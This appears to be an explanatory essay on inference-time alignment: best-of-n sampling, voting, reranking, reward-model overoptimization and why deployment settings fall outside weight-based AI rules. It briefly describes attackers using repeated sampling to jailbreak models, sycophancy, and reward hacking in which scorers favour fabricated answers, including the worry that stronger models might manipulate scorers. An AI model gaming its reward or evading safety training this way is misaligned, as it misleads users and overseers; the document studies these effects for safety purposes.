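# Spending inference compute on alignment, and what training-based AI rules miss

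## How a model's behaviour is set in training and again when it is served

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it once, at great expense, on a large body of writing and then on examples and judgements of good answers. After that, a company serves it, which means running the finished model to answer people's requests. Behaviour depends on both stages. Training determines which answers the model tends to give, while the choices made in serving determine how long it reasons before answering, how many answers it drafts, which of them the user sees, and what instructions come before the user's message.

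Inference-time alignment improves a model's behaviour when it is served. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) defines it as an approach in which the developer keeps the trained model frozen and changes the procedure used to generate its answers. It is a form of test-time scaling, which *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes as giving a model additional computation while it answers, without modifying its weights. Much of the work on test-time scaling is about mathematics and code, and alignment researchers have borrowed its methods.

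### From weights to an answer

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A large model has billions of them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product over its tokens:

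p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

A model's weights determine the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at an early token and produce quite different texts.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before computing probabilities. Suppose that at temperature 1 the first token of a refusal has probability 0.9 and the first token of a compliant answer has probability 0.1. At temperature 0.5 the probability of the compliant token falls to about 0.01, and at temperature 2 it rises to 0.25. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

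In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested how consistently four small open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, responded to harmful requests. Each model received 876 requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw). Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Although the weights and prompts stayed the same, between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one label across the 20 runs. One deviating run in 20 was enough for a request to count, and some of the differences were noise in the labelling. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Larsen examined most closely, labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm. The rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3%, at the highest temperature, where sampling is most random,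 possibly because the text was less coherent.

### Alignment training, the reward model and the reference model

After pre-training, the long first stage of training, a model only predicts how text continues. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to senators, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further from a Llama base, answered in two sentences and stopped.

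That further training is called post-training. Its best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers, many times over, and use the choices to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number estimating how good the answer is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

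The usual reward model ties its scores to human choices by a simple rule, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If r_A is two points higher than r_B, the predicted chance that people will choose A is about 88%. The score therefore predicts what labellers like, and it reflects their habits. For instance, labellers tend to favour longer answers, which Lambert gives as a reason why RLHF makes models wordier.

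Because the score is only a stand-in for quality, developers do not let the algorithm chase it without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, in which π is the model under training and π_ref a frozen model, often the one that came out of fine-tuning:

maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one distribution of answers has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

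π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies the frozen model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. With β at 1, if one answer scores two points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 7.4.

Welleck and colleagues set out several ways to reach the target that the formula describes. A developer can change the weights by reinforcement learning and then sample once, or leave the weights alone and either shift the token probabilities while the model writes or draw many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Because these methods all aim at the same target, it makes sense to speak of doing alignment at inference. They differ in how closely they approach the target and in who pays, since training is a single large expense and the other methods add an expense to every answer.

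In research on inference methods, "reference model" means the model after all its alignment training, sampled once with no selection or search. This differs slightly from the term's meaning in training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model as the baseline for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. With n = 1, best-of-n is the same as the reference model. Raising n raises the reward and moves the served answers further from that baseline.

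### Alignment quality and capability

Alignment quality means how well a model follows instructions, refuses harmful requests, stays honest, and resists manipulation. Capability means what the model can do, such as proving a theorem, repairing a program, or planning an experiment. A well-aligned model would refuse to give a user a synthesis route for a nerve agent even if it were capable of supplying one that works. Extra inference compute can improve either alignment or capability, but evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

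Safety is hard to measure separately from capability. Knowing more facts also raises a model's score on a test of truthfulness, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier research in which scores on safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. If a model's safety score rises after more computation, the increase may therefore partly reflect greater capability.

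Drawing more samples from a model does not guarantee safer answers. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models answered medical questions without documents, with retrieved documents, and with conflicting evidence. The researchers replaced single answers with a majority vote over repeated samples. Across the 24 combinations of model and condition, the average change was below half a percentage point on every measure, far less than the effect of giving the models curated evidence. This counts against the idea that more samples are safer in themselves. It is only weak evidence against methods that select answers with a scorer built for safety, because a majority vote returns whatever the model already answers most often.

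### Inference compute

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model and produce answers, as opposed to training it. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, a model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts, so only the parameters in those parts count as active. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, uses two of its eight expert blocks at a time.

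Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which is more than inference takes. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule together with the inference rule, multiplying inference compute by the number of samples. The following example assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, all active, and leaves out the compute used to read the prompt.

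| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| One answer of 500 tokens | × 500 | 7 × 10¹³ |
| Sixteen such answers, before scoring | × 16 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Training on 1.4 trillion tokens | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |

On these figures, a service would have to give about 8.4 billion single answers to use as much compute as the training run. If it draws sixteen answers per request, it reaches that total after roughly 525 million requests. Popular services handle such volumes, and Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, notes that the cumulative cost of inference already rivals the cost of training and in some cases exceeds it.

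The rule leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to all the earlier ones, and attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. By Prucs and colleagues' formulas, attention in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B takes as much compute per token as everything else combined at a length of around 50,000 tokens. The omission is harmless for short chat answers but not for an agent with a long working session. FLOP are also an imperfect guide to money and time. In Erdil's model, a server with few simultaneous requests spends longer fetching the weights from memory than doing arithmetic with them.

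### The deployment configuration

Everything that someone sets when serving a model makes up its deployment configuration:

- the number of samples per request, and the temperature
- the scorer that chooses among them, if there is one
- the search budget, meaning how many partial answers the software may explore
- the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers
- the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions
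- the tools the model can call, and the scaffold (the surrounding software that splits up tasks and passes text back and forth)
- filters that block certain requests or answers

Users rarely see these settings, which vary between products built on the same weights. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, reports that three coding tools had different defaults. Codex ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, OpenCode requested medium effort for the same model, and Pi left the choice to the server. Someone who switches tools changes how much the model reasons, probably without knowing it. The benchmark therefore treats reasoning settings as part of the system under evaluation.

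Gringras measured how scaffolds affect safety by running six leading models through four safety benchmarks, once directly and once in each of three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored responses in all. Two of the scaffolds had little effect on average, each lowering measured safety by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, which splits a task among several copies of the model and merges their results, lowered it by 7.3 points. The effect also varied widely between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points on the same questions.

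Part of this is an artefact of the splitting step, which dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were in effect given a different test. Across the whole experiment, the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. These results suggest that configuration often makes little difference but sometimes makes a large one, and that the direction for a given model is hard to predict without testing.

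### Three kinds of method

Methods that use inference compute to improve answers are parallel, guided or sequential. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan and asks whether it is brilliant.

A parallel method draws several complete replies, say sixteen, and returns one of them, ideally a candid one. Best-of-n sampling is the main example. It can only choose among replies the model produces anyway. If one reply in ten is candid, sixteen draws contain at least one candid reply about 81% of the time. If only one in a thousand is candid, they contain one less than 2% of the time. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes a similar point about problem-solving, that once the easy problems are solved, each additional one often takes exponentially more computation.

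With a guided method, the software scores partial replies, after each token or each sentence, and steers towards the promising ones. In one version that Welleck and colleagues describe, the software adds a reward to the scores of the most likely next tokens before it picks one. This can help avoid flattery in the first sentence, before the rest of the reply builds on it, but it is hard to judge a reply from its opening.

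A sequential method uses the computation to develop a single response. The model drafts a reply, criticises the draft for flattery and rewrites it, or it reasons at length before writing anything the user sees. Sequential methods are harder to separate from training. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that long reasoning is mainly a property of a class of models, while sampling, search and revision are procedures one can apply to an existing model. Turning up the reasoning effort helps only if the model learned to use it in training.

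Surveys differ slightly in how they group these methods. Xia and colleagues, for instance, count revision and long reasoning as separate categories. Developers also combine the methods. Google's Gemini Deep Think, which reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, uses both parallel sampling and long reasoning.

### Why the distinction matters for rules

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes AI development as a pipeline from pre-training through post-training to deployment. Most AI rules apply either early in this pipeline, through thresholds on training compute, or shortly before release, through a test of the model. Both approaches regulate a particular set of weights, and the test covers only the configurations that the testers ran. A company can later change the reasoning effort, drop a scorer to save money or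 put the model in a new scaffold, all without changing the weights. If the weights can be downloaded, someone unknown to the developer may choose the configuration. Such changes can improve behaviour as easily as worsen it, but a rule based only on the weights does not take them into account.

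## Best-of-n sampling and reranking

In best-of-n sampling, the main parallel method, the serving software takes three steps for each prompt x.

1. It draws n complete answers y₁, …, yₙ from the reference model, each independently of the others.
2. It runs the reward model on every answer to get the scores r(x, y₁), …, r(x, yₙ).
3. It returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

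OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) lists "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as other names for best-of-n sampling, although reranking can also mean ordering candidates by a vote or by several scores combined.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if the developer's view of a good answer changes, best-of-n sampling needs only an updated reward model, whereas a training-based method has to train the language model again. Even a small n can help. People preferred WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looked things up on the web before answering, significantly more often when it drew four answers instead of one. With 64 draws, it did better than the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because 64 attempts visited many more websites.

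Best-of-n sampling works only if at least one of the n answers is good and the scorer picks it. Drawing more answers makes the first more likely but, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes, does not ensure the second. Real reward models make mistakes, which limit how large n can usefully be. The mathematics is easiest to follow if we assume the scorer always ranks answers correctly.

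### How far selection moves the answers

Suppose no two answers get the same score. Let F(y) be the quantile of answer y, meaning the share of the reference model's answers to this prompt that score lower. An answer with F = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of them.

For best-of-n to return y, one of the draws must produce y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws can be the one that produces y, and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y). This gives

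π_n(y) = n × π_ref(y) × F(y)^(n−1)

so the density ratio, the factor by which selection makes an answer more or less likely, is n·F^(n−1). With n = 16 the ratio is 16 for the very best answer, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile and 0.0005 for the median answer. It passes 1 at about the 83rd percentile. Best-of-16 therefore makes roughly the top sixth of answers more common and all the others rarer.

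The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × average of log F

For a single random answer, F is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The returned answer has the largest of n such numbers, and the logarithm of that maximum averages −1/n. Hence

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the chance that the selected answer beats one fresh answer from the reference model. The fresh answer and the n candidates all come from the same model, so each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The fresh answer is best with probability 1/(n + 1), so the win rate is n/(n + 1).

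| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The first three extra draws raise the win rate by 30 percentage points. Going from 64 draws to 1,024 takes sixteen times as much compute and adds 1.4 points. Some of this flattening comes from the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 100% and measures how often the selected answer is better, not how much better it is. At n = 1,024 the typical selected answer is in the top 0.1% of what the model writes, compared with the top 1.5% at n = 64. That difference could matter a great deal for a proof that the model gets right once in 500 attempts, but it is unlikely to matter for a polite reply to a complaint.

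The KL divergence also grows slowly, by less than 1.4 nats each time n quadruples. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats on tasks such as summarisation before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws per prompt to move it that far, so it is better suited to adjusting a model that already behaves fairly well. An advantage of a small divergence is that the served answers keep most of the reference model's abilities, including those the scorer does not measure.

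### Why so simple a method does so well

Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) showed in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n gets nearly the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence from the base model, and that it is essentially equivalent to what RLHF would produce with a suitably rescaled reward. Best-of-16, for example, has a win rate of 94.12%, while the highest win rate any method could reach at the same divergence is 94.13%.

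The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies π_ref by e^(r/β). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reward r with log F and β with 1/(n − 1), so the factor becomes F^(n−1), which gives the best-of-n distribution. Choosing n therefore amounts to choosing β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all changes nothing. Because log F falls steeply as F approaches zero but is almost flat near one, the method works mainly by avoiding bad answers, and much less by separating excellent ones from good ones. This suits safety work, where the worst answers cause most of the harm.

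A related method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, draws answers until one reaches a threshold score. If one answer in 16 passes, it needs 16 draws on average, the same number as best-of-16. Its win rate is higher than that of best-of-16, at 96.9%, but it moves the model further, by 2.77 nats instead of 1.84. Lowering the threshold until it moves the model only 1.84 nats reduces its win rate to 92.0%, below that of best-of-16. A developer mainly concerned with compute might therefore prefer rewind-and-repeat, while one who wants to stay close to a tested model has reason to prefer best-of-n.

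Theorists have disagreed about whether best-of-n is optimal when the reward model makes errors. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that it is suboptimal when the goal is a high average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) responded that a true numerical reward is a somewhat artificial idea, because people usually supply only comparisons between answers. They used win rate instead, and proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is within a logarithmic factor of the best that any method can do by sampling and scoring alone. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success. Win rate seems the better measure for ordinary chat, but it is less obviously right for rare catastrophic answers, where the size of the loss matters as well as its frequency.

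### Why the standard formulas are upper bounds

Many papers had treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is likewise an upper bound on the win rate. Treating either formula as exact assumes that no two draws tie, but a language model can write the same answer twice, and the second copy adds no new option.

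They give the exact probability as

π_n(y) = F_≤(y)ⁿ − F_<(y)ⁿ

Here F_≤ is the chance that one draw scores no higher than y, and F_< is the chance that it scores lower. The first term is the probability that all n draws score no higher than y. The second term removes the cases where all n draws score lower than y.

The simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the good output approaches certainty and the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The usual formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and rises without limit. The win rate against a single draw from the original model levels off at 75%, because half of those draws are equally good and a tie counts as half a win.

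The formulas' error depends on how predictable the answer is. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ for the KL formula and (n − 1)δ/2 for the win rate. For an essay whose most likely version has a probability of one in a million, the KL formula at n = 64 is off by less than 0.01 nats. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B "What is the capital of France?", the KL formula was already noticeably too high at around 20 draws. Many refusals are short and nearly identical, so the formula probably also overstates how far best-of-n shifts the model's outputs on harmful requests that it usually refuses.

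For such cases they propose an estimator that uses ε, the reference model's probability for the answer that best-of-n returned:

KL estimate = (1 − q) × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + q × log(q/ε)

where q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that this answer turns up at least once in n draws. When the answer is very unlikely, q is close to zero and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. When n is large enough to make the answer almost certain to appear, q is close to one and the estimate approaches log(1/ε), which in the two-output example is log 2. The estimate never exceeds the old formula and tracked the true value closely in their tests. They conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical trials agree, but they have no proof. The estimate can also vary a lot from run to run when a rare, high-scoring answer sometimes turns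 up and sometimes does not.

The correction makes best-of-n look better, because studies that plotted win rate against the old formula overstated how far the method moved the model. Beirami and colleagues conclude that n below 1,000 can give very good trade-offs. In the continuous case, 99 draws are enough for a 99% win rate.

### A safety example with a perfect scorer

Suppose a company serves a model that gives bad answers to some prompts. On 99% of prompts, each answer has a 10% chance of being bad, independently of the other draws. On the remaining 1%, every answer is bad, perhaps because the model never learned to refuse requests in a particular language. The scorer never makes a mistake, so best-of-n returns a bad answer only when all n candidates are bad:

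share of bad outputs = 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.01

| n | From the 99% of prompts | From the 1% of prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 1% | 1.99% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 1% | 1.00% |
| 1,024 | practically 0 | 1% | 1.00% |

Four draws get rid of nine-tenths of the bad outputs, and the next thousand get rid of almost nothing.

This is because the density ratio, n·F^(n−1), is never above n, since F is never above 1. Best-of-n can therefore make an answer at most n times as likely as the reference model does. If a good answer has a probability of one in a million, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. If the probability is zero, it stays zero for every n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a matching rule of thumb that n has to be larger than one divided by the best answer's probability to return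 that answer reliably.

The company can get below the floor only by using text that the model would not have written under the same settings. It could return a fixed refusal whenever all the candidates score badly, change the system prompt, use a second model, or train the first one further. In the example, a fixed refusal would make the last 1% of outputs unhelpful instead of bad, which is usually better.

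Testers cannot determine the floor from a failure rate measured on single answers. If every prompt had the same 10.9% chance of a bad answer, best-of-4 would leave 0.014% of outputs bad, about a seventieth of the rate in the example. Testers can distinguish this case from the example only by drawing many answers to the same prompt, as Larsen did with 20 runs per request.

Success rates on real prompts are spread out rather than split into two neat groups, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works out what follows. If a model succeeds on a given problem with probability s, its chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − s)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. The average over many problems can fall much more slowly, as a power of n, if enough of them have a very small s. For example, if s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(n + 1). That is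 20% after four draws and 1.5% after 64, and halving it again takes about 64 more. The failure rate then keeps falling slowly instead of stopping at the sharp floor in the table, but the practical lesson about extra draws is much the same.

An experiment with real models had a similar outcome. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, removed the candidates it classified as unsafe, and a second classifier checked the rest. With one draw, 9.1% of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 draws, 1.6% of cases still had only unsafe candidates after filtering, so no way of ranking them could have produced a safe answer. These cases are partly due to mistakes by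 the filter, which a perfect scorer would not make. Without those mistakes, the system would have returned nothing.

The same arithmetic helps an attacker who can sample freely and uses best-of-n to select the most harmful reply. Beirami and colleagues warn that this is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get around its safety training. If a model gives a dangerous answer in an average of one in 1,000 draws, an attacker who makes 1,000 draws has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

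### Softer selection

Plain best-of-n always takes the top score, and its only setting is a whole number. Soft best-of-n adds a second setting, a temperature λ. The software draws n answers and scores them as before, then picks one at random, with probabilities in proportion to the exponentiated scores:

P(return answer i) = e^(rᵢ/λ) / (e^(r₁/λ) + … + e^(rₙ/λ))

If four candidates score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the software returns them with probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3% at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, the top candidate's probability rises to 86%. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes plain best-of-n. As λ grows without limit, the choice becomes uniformly random, which is the same as sampling once from the reference model.

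For a fixed temperature λ, drawing more samples brings the served answers closer to the RLHF solution, π_ref × e^(r/λ). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. With λ = 1 and 16 draws, that is 0.017 nats. With λ = 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 320,000 draws, because at a low temperature the RLHF solution gives the best answer almost every time, and that answer has to be sampled before it can be served.

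In one example from that paper, with three possible answers, plain best-of-n fell short of the best trade-off between average reward and KL divergence until n reached about 50, while soft best-of-n came close to it at every n. This is consistent with plain best-of-n being nearly optimal, because that result concerns win rate rather than average reward. Soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a developer who changes the reward model must set λ again. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) found in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

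Sriraman and Block propose a variant that is easier to set up. The software draws n answers and returns one at random from a fixed top-scoring fraction, such as the top four of 64. As n grows, the distribution of returned answers approaches that of rewind-and-repeat with a score threshold that one answer in 16 passes. No answer becomes more than about 16 times as likely as before, however large n is, so a developer can raise n without selecting ever harder on the reward model's score.

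### Voting and consensus

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no scorer. The software draws n answers, extracts the final result from each, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter, and returns the most common one. A theorem in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that, as n grows, the chance of returning the correct answer approaches 100% if that answer is the model's single most likely one, and zero if some wrong answer is more likely. For example, if a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the theorem's bound implies that a vote over 256 draws is right less than 2.1% of the time, while best-of-256 with a perfect scorer would almost always be right.

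Voting on whether to refuse a request works the same way. If a model refuses a harmful request in 60% of draws, a majority vote over 15 draws refuses it 79% of the time. If the model refuses in only 40% of draws, the vote refuses 21% of the time. Voting makes a model more consistent, which helps when its most frequent answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

Weighted voting adds up the reward model's scores for each final answer, so an answer's total depends on both how often it appears and how well it scores. This method can fall short even with an accurate reward model, and *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that the shortfall can persist however many samples the software draws. For example, if 45 samples reach the same wrong answer and score 0.5 each, their total of 22.5 beats the 21 points of 30 correct samples that score 0.7 each, whereas plain best-of-n would pick a correct sample.

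*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas differently. The method takes many random subsets of the n answers, finds the top-scoring answer in each, and returns the final result that wins most often. It needs little extra computation because it reuses the existing answers and scores. It beat plain best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. It helps because imperfect scorers often favour the right answer without picking it every time. The tasks had definite final answers, so the result is evidence about capability and only indirectly about alignment.

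Open-ended replies rarely match word for word, so a vote needs a measure of similarity. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, computes a centre for the group, and favours the answer nearest to it. This filters out strange answers, but it would not help the user with the weak business plan if most of the model's replies were flattering, because the centre would then be close to the flattering replies.

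### Reranking with several scorers

A good answer usually has to meet more than one standard, and the standards can conflict. DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow is an early example. When its developers trained it only to produce replies that people preferred, people did prefer them, but it also broke the rules more often. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how Sparrow used two scorers when it was running. It wrote four replies directly and four based on web search results. One reward model estimated how much people would like each of the eight replies, and another estimated the probability that the reply followed each rule. Sparrow sent the reply with the highest combined score:

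combined score = P(people prefer it to an average reply) × geometric mean of P(follows rule i)

The researchers found that, with reranking, people consistently preferred Sparrow's replies more often than those of versions that relied on prompting alone. Reranking also determined when Sparrow showed evidence from the web, because the preference scorer rated well-supported factual replies highly and penalized pointless citations.

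Choosing how to combine the scores is a safety decision. In a geometric mean, one bad value counts for less as the number of rules grows. With 18 rules, a reply that certainly follows 17 but has only a 1% chance of following the last still gets a rule score of 0.77. If its preference score is 0.9, its combined score is 0.70, higher than that of a harmless reply with a perfect rule score and a preference score of 0.6. Using the lowest rule score instead of the mean would reverse the ranking.

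Another option is to use the safety scorer as a filter and let the preference scorer rank whatever passes. A high preference score then can't make up for a clear violation, but the ranking still affects whether an unsafe reply that the filter misses gets chosen. Wachi and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidates and the filter the same and changing only the reward model that did the ranking. With one reward model, the share of unsafe answers rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The difference came from which of the remaining answers each reward model scored highest.

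## When the scorer is wrong: the limits of selection

A reward model can rank nearly all answers correctly, and best-of-n sampling with it can still give worse results as n grows. The software selects the answer with the highest score, whether that score is high because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more answers the software draws, the more likely it is that one of them has a mistakenly high score.

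### A worked example

Suppose a company serves a model that answers medical questions. In 999 draws out of 1,000, the answer is honest. Its true quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the reward model's score equals that quality. In the remaining draw, the answer supports a false claim with an invented study. Its true quality is 0, but the reward model gives it a 2, more than any honest answer can get.

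Best-of-n returns an honest answer only if none of the n candidates is a fabrication, which has probability 0.999ⁿ. The best of n honest answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1). Hence

average true quality = 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1)

| n | Share of served answers that are fabricated | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
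| 31 | 3.1% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | 1.64 | 0.36 |

True quality peaks at n = 31. By n = 1,024, the served answers are worse on average than a single draw, even though their average score has more than tripled. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem, because the reward model picks the worse of two random answers only about 0.2% of the time.

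### Measuring overoptimization

Asking people to judge enough answers to trace such a curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n to select answers by proxy score and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

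For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, which the researchers computed from n with the usual formula. Reward is measured relative to the reference model's average, so it is zero at d = 0. They fitted α and β separately for each proxy, and this β is unrelated to the penalty in the RLHF objective. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the reward peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β). It falls back to zero at twice that distance, d = α/β.

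Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, which are invented values. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws a third of the peak gain is gone, and all of it is gone at about 24 million. The decline is much slower than in the medical example, where a single kind of answer outscores everything else.

The formula is a fit to data and has no derivation. But Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

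They attribute the curve's decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true quality cannot explain the decline, because true quality would still improve with every extra draw. Such noise does make selection favour lucky answers as well as good ones, and when it varies as much as the quality does, only half of any rise in the score is real.

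There was less overoptimization with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. A limit in nats that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

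The gold model stands in for people, so the curve doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a scorer, and that the pattern might not hold for models that can.

A more recent paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), used a stronger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and examined how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data. The gain at the best n rose linearly with √(log M), which grows by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M explained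 only 57.1%. The trend persisted when added noise changed a third of the labels. More preference data therefore raises the peak, but each further improvement takes many times more data.

### What a small average error allows

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) examine what guarantees are possible with an imperfect reward model. They measure success by regret, which is how far the average true reward of the served answers falls below that of a better comparison model's answers. Their guarantees depend on two quantities.

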